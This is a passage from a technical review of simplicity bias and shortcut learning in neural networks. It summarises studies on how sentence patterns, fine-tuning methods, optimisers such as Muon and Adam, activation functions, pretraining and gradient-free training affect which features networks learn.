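Each cue alone has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, so the rule is a staircase, in which learning the single cues can help the network learn their product. A password experiment with an exclusive-or rule would be a harder test, because neither cue alone would predict the label.

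### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tests whether models use a sentence's grammar as a cue to its subject area. It represents grammar as a sequence of word types, such as adverb, verb and noun. In its opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence.

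For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements that link pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with the usual pattern and with one borrowed from another area. Each entry shows the accuracy with the usual pattern, followed by the accuracy with the borrowed one:

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
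|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words of the same type | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the usual pattern, the models did as well when the connecting words were antonyms as when they were synonyms, so they made little use of what those words meant. But accuracy collapsed with random words, so the pattern alone was not enough. Larger models handled paraphrases better but were not reliably less dependent on the pattern.

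The sentence pattern is a context-level cue, but using it does not lower the interaction order here, because the model still has to combine it with the name "Paris" to answer "France". The model uses the pattern instead of the question's meaning, perhaps because the pattern is more available, in the sense used for image features.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on labelling the sentiment of short messages. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, three models were less accurate on unfamiliar patterns than on familiar ones. OLMo-2-7B scored 48% against 85%, GPT-4o-mini 44% against 100%, and GPT-4o 36% against 69%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. The researchers report that unfamiliar patterns can also change whether a model refuses a request.

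These gaps are weaker evidence than the controlled test. A pattern counted as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise, so the two groups would probably differ somewhat even without a shortcut. OLMo-2-7B is also the only one of these models known to have trained on the relevant data.

### Three training methods, uneven effects

A spurious pattern in the fine-tuning data does not always reduce accuracy. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained such a pattern. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the given answers, with two methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman–Tversky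 optimisation (KTO). The table shows the average accuracy at 10%, then at 90%:

| Pattern in the preferred answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: result always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
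| Questions on a text: found in the last 70% of it | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a text: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The largest drop in accuracy came from "no answer", which is a constant output and therefore a rule of order 0. Extra words and dates had little effect. A model can learn to add a date and still answer the question, so unchanged accuracy does not show that it failed to learn the pattern.

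Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task. Their comparison also reflects different amounts of training, since supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one at 0.000003. DPO may have been less affected by the "no answer" pattern partly because it changed the model less.

### Predicting which cue wins

Researchers have been trying to predict which feature a fine-tuned language model will use since models were much smaller. Lovering and colleagues showed in 2021 that supervised fine-tuning favours features that are easy to extract from the pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same holds when a model learns from rewards instead of example answers.

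Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone if a target feature was present and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. They measured how extractable each feature was by its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels using a classifier trained on the model's representations.

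When the target and spurious features always agreed in training, the model did better on prompts where they disagreed if the target was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets required more counterexamples, meaning prompts with the spurious feature but not the target. The model handled these prompts well only when they made up 1% of the training data in an easy task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces.

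Even then, the model may not have learned the target. With 50% counterexamples, the target was present in only a quarter of the prompts, so always writing negative text was right 75% of the time. The model seems to have done this in the space-counting task, since its reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features.

Later experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small modern language model, compared 37 features of text in pairs. In one case, researchers fine-tuned the model to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, so language and type of text predicted the label equally well. To see which feature the model relied on, they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, and it classified them by language.

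The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its *feature strength*. The difference between two strengths predicts how strongly the model prefers one feature to the other, as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. The strengths correctly predicted the preferred feature in 92.4% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Character substitutions, such as "3" for "e", and the language of the text were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and flattery were among the weakest. When lying was paired with emotional tone, the model classified a passage by its tone even if every sentence in it was false.

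Interaction order alone does not explain this ranking, since each feature predicts the label on its own. Strong features often show in almost every word, while detecting a lie requires comparing a statement with knowledge about the world. A single number per feature does not always predict which feature the model will use. The model used mood to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones, but used confidence to separate confident, sad passages from hesitant, happy ones. An automated system carried out most of these experiments under human direction. The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, though they expect the overall picture to hold.

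They also added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature. The number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. This roughly matches the simplified exclusive-or model, where the number of counterexamples needed also depended only weakly on their share.

In a further test, they added to the training data all the examples of one kind in which the features disagreed, and held back the other kind. For the Spanish case, this could mean adding English code to the training data and testing on Spanish prose. The model then followed the weaker feature on the held-back examples for 69% of the pairs, but it usually failed to do so when one feature was much stronger than the other. When the two features were similar in strength, the model used neither in about 40% of runs and gave nearly every passage the same label.

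## How the optimiser, the architecture and earlier training change the order

Most theories of learning order assume plain gradient descent with small steps, in a network that starts from random weights. In practice, people often use other optimisers, take larger steps and start from a pretrained network. Each of these choices can shorten the time between learning a simple cue and learning a complex rule, and some can remove or reverse the order.

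### Equal steps in every direction

Muon is a recent optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. The layer's gradient is also a matrix, which the singular value decomposition splits into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value. If two pairs have singular values of 1 and 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first pair as along the second. Muon keeps the directions but sets all non-zero singular values to about 1, so it moves about equally far along both. It does this to a running average of gradients, using a fast approximation. *Spectral gradient descent* is a simplified version for theoretical work that computes the decomposition exactly and does not average gradients.

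Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, calculated its course for a linear network with squared error. Their classes are round clouds of points, as in Lim and colleagues' kernel model, so each class supplies one direction that stays the same throughout training. Spectral descent increases the weight along each of them by the same amount per step until that weight reaches its final value. Plain descent starts at a speed proportional to the class's share of the data. With a learning rate of 1, centres at distance 1 and a variance of 0.125, their formulas give:

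| Share of the data | Final weight | Plain: weight at time 0.5 | Spectral: weight at time 0.5 | Plain: time to reach 95% | Spectral: time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 9.2 | 0.62 |

The same learning rate produces steps of different sizes in the two methods, so only the differences between rows matter. Spectral descent learns all the classes at the same speed and reverses the order in which they finish, because the rarest class has the least distance to cover. Both methods end at the same weights, so in this model spectral descent changes the order of learning without changing what the trained model relies on. Dividing the whole gradient by its length would not change the order, since it only speeds up movement along the path that plain descent takes.

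In a network with two linear layers and small initial weights, plain gradient descent learns the directions in separate stages, with a plateau near each saddle. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain that spectral descent avoids these plateaus. The gradient is tiny near a saddle, but spectral descent rescales it to restore its size, so all directions grow together. They prove a similar result for linear attention, where spectral descent trains all heads at the same time and plain gradient descent trains them one by one.

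### Strong cues and weak cues

Taking equal steps in all directions helps against a shortcut if the cue is a stronger direction in the data than the core feature. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. Colour corresponded to the strongest directions in these pictures, and digit shape to weaker ones. All the optimisers they compared soon classified pictures with the usual colour almost perfectly, but Muon, which takes equal steps, improved much earlier than the others on pictures with the opposite colour.

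Dragutinović and colleagues tested a weak cue by adding one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that revealed which digit it was. They then checked which feature each network relied on by showing it pictures where the pixel belonged to a different digit. The network trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit's shape for a long time, while the one trained with Muon soon relied on the pixel as well and ended up relying on it more. When they made the pixel brighter, however, Muon did better than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel.

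Interaction order can also be a misleading measure of simplicity. SGD learned the single-pixel rule after the shape, even though the shape involves many pixels. The strength of a feature in the data can matter more than the number of inputs it combines.

Removing the order also worsened generalisation when a task had a shared structure that the network could learn. In one experiment, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 in seven encodings and had to produce the matching output through one of seven output layers. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and output layer. With SGD, the network also gave correct answers for the other 35, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, as the task requires. With spectral descent, it learned the 14 combinations equally well but failed on most of the others.

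A small transformer showed the same difference when trained to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The version trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2, whereas the version trained with Muon did poorly on it. Dragutinović and colleagues' explanation is that learning in stages acts as a curriculum, so the network learns what the cases have in common before it fits each one. Introducing the training data in stages did not help Muon, but imposing an order in which it learned the weights did. These tasks are small and designed for the purpose, so they do not show how often large models trained with Muon have this problem.

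### A strong direction that predicts nothing

The direction along which the inputs vary most need not predict the label. In *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026) study phase retrieval, where the label is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction, plus noise. The inputs vary much more along a second direction, which is perpendicular to the first and carries no information about the label. The network squares the value of each unit and adds up the results.

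If the variance is 1 + λ along the strong direction and 1 along all others, plain gradient descent from small weights makes the weights grow exponentially, at rates proportional to 1 + λ for the strong direction, 3 for the informative one and 1 for the rest. With λ = 20, the weights along the strong direction grow about 1,100-fold in the time the informative ones take to grow 2.7-fold. The labels are positive on average and the outputs start near zero, so the network in effect fits a constant first. It does this with the strong direction rather than the informative one because putting weight on the direction with the most variance raises the average output fastest.

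Spectral descent increases the weights along all directions at the same rate, so the strong direction gains no lead. With plain descent, the informative direction takes over later, when the strong one stops growing. The choice of optimiser therefore changes the length of the delay here, but the network eventually learns the informative direction with either method. Braun and colleagues' theory uses exact averages over the data, but in their simulations spectral descent also did better with limited samples and other patterns of variance.

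Strong directions do not always delay learning. They helped in Ricci and colleagues' model of image textures because the informative wave was one of them.

### Adam and the sign of the gradient

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Without averaging over time, Adam becomes *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Muon also equalises step sizes, but across the directions in a layer rather than across individual weights.

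*The Rich and the Simple* compares two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent and by sign descent. In its artificial data, one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. Horizontal position alone separates most examples, but the best boundary is bent and also uses vertical position. Under plain descent, all units turn towards the horizontal direction, which gives a straight boundary. Under sign descent, the smaller vertical gradient moves the weights as far as the horizontal one, so many units end up pointing diagonally and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. In simulations with limited data and the logistic loss, the bent boundary raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

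The differences were larger on images with a spurious cue. One task was to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, with a red or green patch that always matched the class in training. The other used digits stacked on photographs of cars and trucks, where the photograph determined the label:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with the patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Stacked pictures, 5% exceptions in training: worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
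| The same networks with a retrained last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Stacked pictures, 1% exceptions in training: worst group | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| The same networks with a retrained last layer | 60.4% | 71.4% |

Adam helped the network represent the photographs, which narrowed the gap between photograph and digit, but both networks still relied heavily on the digit in the stacked pictures. Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

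Tuning may explain part of the difference. On the two image benchmarks, the researchers tried several settings for Adam but took those for SGD from earlier work. Vasudeva and colleagues later searched a wider range of settings for every optimiser, and SGD still had the lowest worst-group accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI. Adam did better than Muon on MultiNLI and about as well on CelebA after enough training, so learning all directions at equal speed cannot be the only way to reduce reliance on a cue.

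### Larger steps

The size of the steps also matters when the optimiser stays the same. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* varied the learning rate on a range of datasets with spurious cues. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy for each range of learning rates. The test data were balanced so that the cue no longer predicted the label, except for CelebA, where the figures are for the worst group:

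| Task | Cue | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | parity of fewer inputs | fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Left one of two digits | brighter digit on the right | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Coloured digits | colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Photographs in ten classes | digit above the photograph | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Photographs in ten classes | digit above the photograph | fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
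| Hair colour (CelebA) | gender | pretrained vision transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

In the proposed mechanism, the network first fits the cue, whatever the learning rate. Large steps then make its scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, even on examples that contradict the cue. Suppose 10 of the 100 examples in a batch are exceptions. If the network uses only the cue, the exceptions account for 32% of the logistic loss when its margins have size 1, and 99% when they have size 5. The gradient then pushes strongly against the cue, and units that depend on it lose their influence.

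This fits the exclusive-or calculation, where the opposing pushes on the cue cancel at a margin of 2.2 for the same share of exceptions. Small steps let the margin settle near that value, but large steps can overshoot it. In the experiments, final accuracy was closely related to the largest share of the loss that came from the exceptions at any point in training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

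On the coloured digits and the pairs of digits, the average losses of ordinary examples and exceptions were closer to equal at low learning rates than at high ones. Puli and colleagues had suggested that high learning rates help by making the margins more equal, but this does not explain the benefit in these cases.

The effect arises early. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network trained at a high learning rate kept almost all of the benefit when the rate was cut to a hundredth over the first 1,000 steps. The learning rate thus mainly changes how long the network relies on the cue, rather than which feature it learns first. Other settings can have a similar effect. On the ten-class photographs, the best batch size, momentum or penalty on large weights gave 46% to 47%, about the same as the best learning rate.

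Before each update, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss and computes the gradient there. This steers training away from solutions where small weight changes would sharply raise the loss. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, argue that SAM strengthens simplicity bias. They call a solution simple if it uses the same features for many examples instead of memorising each one. This bias need not favour shortcuts, because a network that relies on a cue has to memorise the examples where the cue fails. In the learning-rate study, a variant of SAM reached 34% on the ten-class photographs at its best setting and 26% at its worst.

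### Units that make an interaction easy

The architecture determines which functions a network can compute with few units. A single ReLU unit cannot compute exclusive-or, but a unit that squares its input can, because

(x1 + x2)² = 2 + 2·x1·x2

for inputs of +1 and −1. In the running example, a network of such units without bias terms would learn the rule −x1·x2 and ignore the cue x3. Its output stays the same when all inputs change sign, whereas x3 itself changes sign, so the network has no way to use x3. Replacing the ReLU units thus reverses the preference completely, with the same data and the same optimiser.

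In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched automatically for suitable activation functions. They represented the activation function as about 50 connected points and trained it in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and the outer loop adjusted the activation function to improve performance on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples, so a network is simple in their sense if its output varies slowly.

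The search found little to improve for image classification. Starting from ReLU, it produced a smooth variant much like GeLU, which is already in common use. When networks instead predicted an image's class number as a quantity, irregular activation functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed this gap. The best level of complexity varied between these datasets.

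One test of shortcut learning used pictures that combined a digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the label in training. A ReLU network relied on the digit and recognised the photographs no better than chance. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, the network used them much more. But after long training it again relied mainly on the digit, so the new function changed the order in which the network learned the features more than it changed the final outcome. The method also needed held-out pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which feature was the shortcut.

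The effects were largest on arithmetic tasks such as (x1 + x2) mod 13. This task is a pure interaction, because neither number alone helps predict the answer. ReLU networks often memorise the training examples of such tasks long before they answer new ones correctly, a delay known as *grokking*. The learned activation functions largely eliminated this delay. They looked like sine waves, which suit sums that wrap around to zero. Training on addition modulo 27 was about ten times faster. A single function optimised for 22 arithmetic tasks together gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

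### Parity in two architectures

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a three-layer fully connected network with a small transformer on parities of half the inputs. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both reliably learned the parity of 8 out of 16 inputs. With 80,000 examples, the fully connected network learned 11 out of 22, but the transformer could not fit even its training data for 9 out of 18. It learned this task perfectly with ten times as many steps. Repeating a smaller set of examples evidently made training faster. Another remedy was to use a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of training and then all of them.

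When some training labels were wrong, the transformer was less affected than the fully connected network, but it had more difficulty with parities of many inputs. Its stronger simplicity bias kept it from memorising noise and from learning complex rules.

A further experiment combined five weak features with a strong one. Each weak feature was a parity over 2, 4 or 6 inputs and was right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right 68% of the time. The strong feature was always right but could involve more inputs. With 8,000 examples, the fully connected network and the transformer both fitted about 99.9% of the training data but struggled to use the strong feature once it covered 10 or more inputs, so they must have memorised much of the rest. When the weak features had only 2 inputs each, the networks struggled only once the strong feature covered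 14 or more. The simplest cues interfered least, perhaps because they left fewer inputs to search. With unlimited fresh data, the fully connected network improved, while the transformer often did worse.

Both networks in this comparison learn parities of few inputs more easily than parities of many, but the size of the gap differs between them. The transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and was trained with different settings, so the results do not isolate the effect of attention.

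### What pretraining makes simple

Pretraining can change the interaction order of a rule by giving the network a feature that already combines several inputs. Suppose a pretrained network in the exclusive-or example has a unit h that computes −x1·x2. The rule "answer h" then has order 1, like "answer x3". If you train only a new last layer, with squared error and both weights starting at zero, the weights develop as follows for λ = 0.1:

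| Training time | Weight on h | Weight on x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

The core feature now leads from the start because its correlation with the label is 1, compared with 0.8 for the cue. The network still uses the cue for a while because the two features overlap.

The feature must also be large enough in the representation. If the outputs of h are only half as large as x3, h's contribution to the answer initially grows at a rate of 0.25, compared with 0.8 for the cue, so the network again learns the cue faster. Pretraining can also make cues more available, because a network that has learned to recognise animals may also have learned to recognise water and grass. Whether pretraining helps therefore depends on which features it makes strong and easy to read.

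The clearest test of pretraining's effect is to train the same network with and without it and compare how much each version relies on the cue. Lim and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs comes close to this, and pretraining reversed the preference for fur colour. On waterbirds, however, the shortcut remained more available even in a pretrained network.

In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, training on the difficult feature first narrowed the gap between the easy and difficult features but did not close it. Refinetti and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-18 still learned low-order statistics first.

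## Whether gradient descent is the cause

Changing the optimiser can change which feature a network learns first, so gradient descent has some influence on the order, but it may not be the main cause. The network may be biased towards simple functions whatever method finds its weights, or simple patterns may be more common in the data. Another possibility is that learning works like compression, in which case which feature a network learns would depend on the amount of data. Researchers can test these three explanations, respectively, by finding weights without gradients, making a pattern rarer without making it more complex, and varying the number of training examples.

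### The functions that random weights compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied what networks compute before any training. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

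The frequency of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7·r), so about 1.1% of the networks computed the most common one. If all functions were equally likely, practically none would appear twice. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure that is low when a string can be compressed well by reusing pieces that have already appeared.

Even so, a random network need not usually compute a simple function, because complex functions are far more numerous. Suppose each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of any particular function but doubles the number of functions. A random network is then as likely to compute a function with 20 bits of complexity as one with 100. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found nearly this balance in a ten-layer tanh network with seven inputs. The network is still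 strongly biased toward simplicity, since a function picked uniformly at random from all possible functions would almost always be complex.

They then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained both versions with a variant of SGD on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors. On the other 64 inputs, the network with the weaker bias did considerably worse when the target was simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex. A learner that picks at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on the unseen inputs.

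Wider initial weights also change how gradient descent proceeds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. Mingard and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They predicted the main trends in the trained networks' complexity from two quantities that don't involve gradients: how often random weights produce each level of complexity, and how well functions of that complexity can fit the data.

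How much of the initial bias survives depends on the training method. Das and colleagues trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with initial weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although training accuracy was always at least 99.5%. Test accuracy varied by only about 4 percentage points with Adam and Muon, and not at all with a well-tuned version of SGD. The experiment varied only the scale of the initial weights, so a preference built into the architecture could have survived in every case.

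### Training by guesswork

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested whether networks generalise when trained without gradients. Their simplest method, *guess and check*, draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeps the network only if it classifies all the training examples correctly. Coin tosses would label 16 two-class examples correctly once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion, so the method is practical only for tiny training sets. They trained a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights on 2 to 32 pictures from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

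Such a network can fit its training pictures and still get 10,000 test pictures wrong, but guessing rarely produced solutions that bad. At similar training loss, the guessed networks did about as well on new pictures as those trained with SGD. This led to the *volume hypothesis* that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that do not. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to the way the architecture turns weights into functions. The result also held with squared error, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

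The comparison depends on matching the loss. In slides on their paper, Chiang and colleagues note that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. For larger training sets, they used searches that try changes to the weights and keep improvements, and the resulting networks also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But these searches still lower the loss step by step, so they might learn easy features first for the same reason gradient descent does.

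In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of the agreement between SGD and guess and check to a poor choice of initial weights for SGD. Initial weights between −1 and 1 produce such large outputs that the loss almost vanishes once every training picture is classified correctly, and SGD nearly stops. With 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, since rescaling a layer's weights does not change which class a ReLU network chooses. SGD also improved almost all the guessed networks when it started from their weights, even though those networks already fitted the training pictures.

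On this task, the architecture alone raises accuracy from 50% to about 83%, and SGD then removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks helped SGD but not guess and check.

Theory suggests that the answer depends on the network's width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements by multiplying several weight matrices. They proved that with linear or tanh units, guess and check gets worse as the layers become wider, until it does no better than random weights that ignore the training data. Gradient descent does well on such problems, so it is necessary in this setting. With linear units and suitably normalised weights, adding layers improves guess and check and eventually makes it perfect, but in Peleg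 and Hein's image classifiers, extra layers made it worse.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can compute the right answers. A network of width W and depth D, chosen at random from those that fit n training examples, then gets at most a fraction of about w·d·W·D/n of new inputs wrong, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because a large network can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways. The bound grows in proportion to W, while the number of weights grows as W², so extra width does relatively little harm. Nobody could choose a network of practical size at random in this way.

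These results are about the finished network and don't challenge gradient descent as the explanation for the order of learning. Guess and check has no intermediate stages, because each guess is independent of the last. Mingard and colleagues likewise compared trained networks only when they first reached zero training error. The experiments on digits and photographs also used test pictures similar to the training pictures, so a shortcut would work on both. It remains an open question whether a network found by guessing would rely on the grass or the cow.

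### Common patterns and simple patterns

Biderman and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that training favours common patterns, and that simple patterns are learned first only because they are common. This is plausible because a combination can never be more common than its parts. For example, the phrase "red truck" occurs at most as often as the word "red", so language models might learn single words before pairs only because single words are more common.

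Artificial data can separate the two explanations. If each input is a coin toss worth +1 or -1, then x1 and the product x1·x2·x3 are each +1 half the time, and either can fully determine the label. Networks still learn the single input much faster. Rahaman and colleagues' network fitted slow waves before fast ones even when the fast ones had larger amplitudes. In Shah and colleagues' main experiments, every coordinate predicted the label in every example, yet the networks used only the one with the simplest boundary. How often a pattern appears in the data cannot explain these results.

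Frequency affects the order of learning when complexity stays the same. In the linear models of Lim and colleagues and of Vasudeva and colleagues, gradient descent learns large clusters before small ones that are otherwise alike. These models contain no interactions, so they do not show whether a complex pattern could be learned before a simple one if it were common enough. One way to test this is to edit a text collection so that a rule that depends on two preceding words applies as often as a rule that depends on one, then record when a language model learns each.

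### Learning as compression

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* describes training as a search for the shortest message that would let someone who has the inputs recover all the labels. The message first describes a rule and then supplies the information that the rule leaves out. For N examples, its expected length is

L + N·c

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and c is the average of −log₂ p, with p the probability that the rule gives the correct label. With two equally common classes, guessing costs 1 bit per label. A rule that is right 90% of the time, and 90% confident, costs 0.47 bits. A perfect and fully confident rule costs nothing.

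A rule with a longer description replaces a simpler one when the saving on the labels exceeds the extra cost of describing it. If the simpler rule has costs L1 and c1 and the more complex one L2 and c2, this happens when

N > (L2 − L1)/(c1 − c2)

Suppose the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Colour predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Shape does so 85% of the time, because some labels are wrong. The pictures come from two sources in which the colours have opposite meanings, and a watermark at the edge of each picture identifies its source. A network that memorises all the watermarks can use the colour to predict every label correctly, but this fails on pictures from a new source with unfamiliar watermarks.

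If describing these rules costs 50 bits for colour, 500 for shape and 5,000 for watermark and colour (invented figures), the total lengths in bits are:

| Examples | Guessing | Colour | Shape | Watermark and colour | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 561 | 5,000 | guessing |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 861 | 1,110 | 5,000 | colour |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,106 | 3,549 | 5,000 | shape |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,163 | 6,598 | 5,000 | watermark and colour |

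Shape replaces colour at about 2,230 examples, and the watermark rule replaces shape at about 7,380. More data therefore first removes the shortcut and later makes the network rely on a complex cue that is just as unreliable. Between these two points, the limited amount of data keeps the network from relying on the complex cue.

The paper tested both changes separately, using a small fully connected network and coloured digits. When colour was right 75% of the time and shape was always right, the network relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. In the other test, shape was right 85% of the time, colour alone predicted nothing, and each source had 50 watermarks. The network relied on shape most at medium dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks at larger ones. Across many variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.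 However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory assumes that they use one feature at a time.

Increasing the number of watermarks delayed the switch to them, as predicted for a more complex cue. But it also made each watermark rarer. If the sources are equally common, each watermark appears in 25% of the pictures when there are 2 per source, and in 1% when there are 50. The delay could therefore be due to complexity, rarity or both, so the test does not answer Biderman and colleagues' objection.

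The theory also concerns dataset size, not training time. Each point in the experiments comes from a separate network trained until it stopped improving. A network trained on 10,000 examples might still learn colour first, then shape, then the watermarks, but this theory alone does not predict that order.

### When the shorter rule comes later

If description length meant the length of a formula, the compression account would fail on the exclusive-or example. With 100 inputs, naming one input takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits and naming a pair takes log₂ 4,950 = 12.3 bits. Adding one bit for the sign gives 7.6 bits for the cue and 13.3 for the product. For λ = 0.1, each label then takes another 0.47 bits with the cue and none with the product. The product gives the shortest total from 14 examples onward, and with fewer examples, guessing takes fewer bits than using the cue. An ideal compressor would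 therefore never use the cue, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks learned it first.

Grokking, where a network memorises its training examples long before it can answer new ones, gives an even clearer contrast. In a typical task, a network learns to divide whole numbers modulo 97, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. Excluding division by zero, there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible questions. If 30% of them are in the training set, the network first memorises their answers, which take about 18,000 bits to list, even though a program for modular division is only a few lines long.

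Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, tracked the network's complexity on this task. They measured its output along straight lines between pairs of examples and approximated each resulting curve by a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. The *effective degree* is the sum of each degree times the absolute value of its coefficient, averaged over many lines. For a line with coefficients of 1 for degree 1, 0.5 for degree 2 and 0.1 for degree 5, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The effective degree is higher when the output swings back and forth between examples than when it changes evenly.

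The effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where the loss on held-out examples dropped, and then fell. By this measure too, the network learned a complex solution before a simpler one.

Zhang and colleagues also penalised effective degree during training, which raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%. They report that the penalty can fail when simpler features are easy to exploit but less useful for robust generalisation, which is true of shortcuts.

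### What lowers the loss soonest

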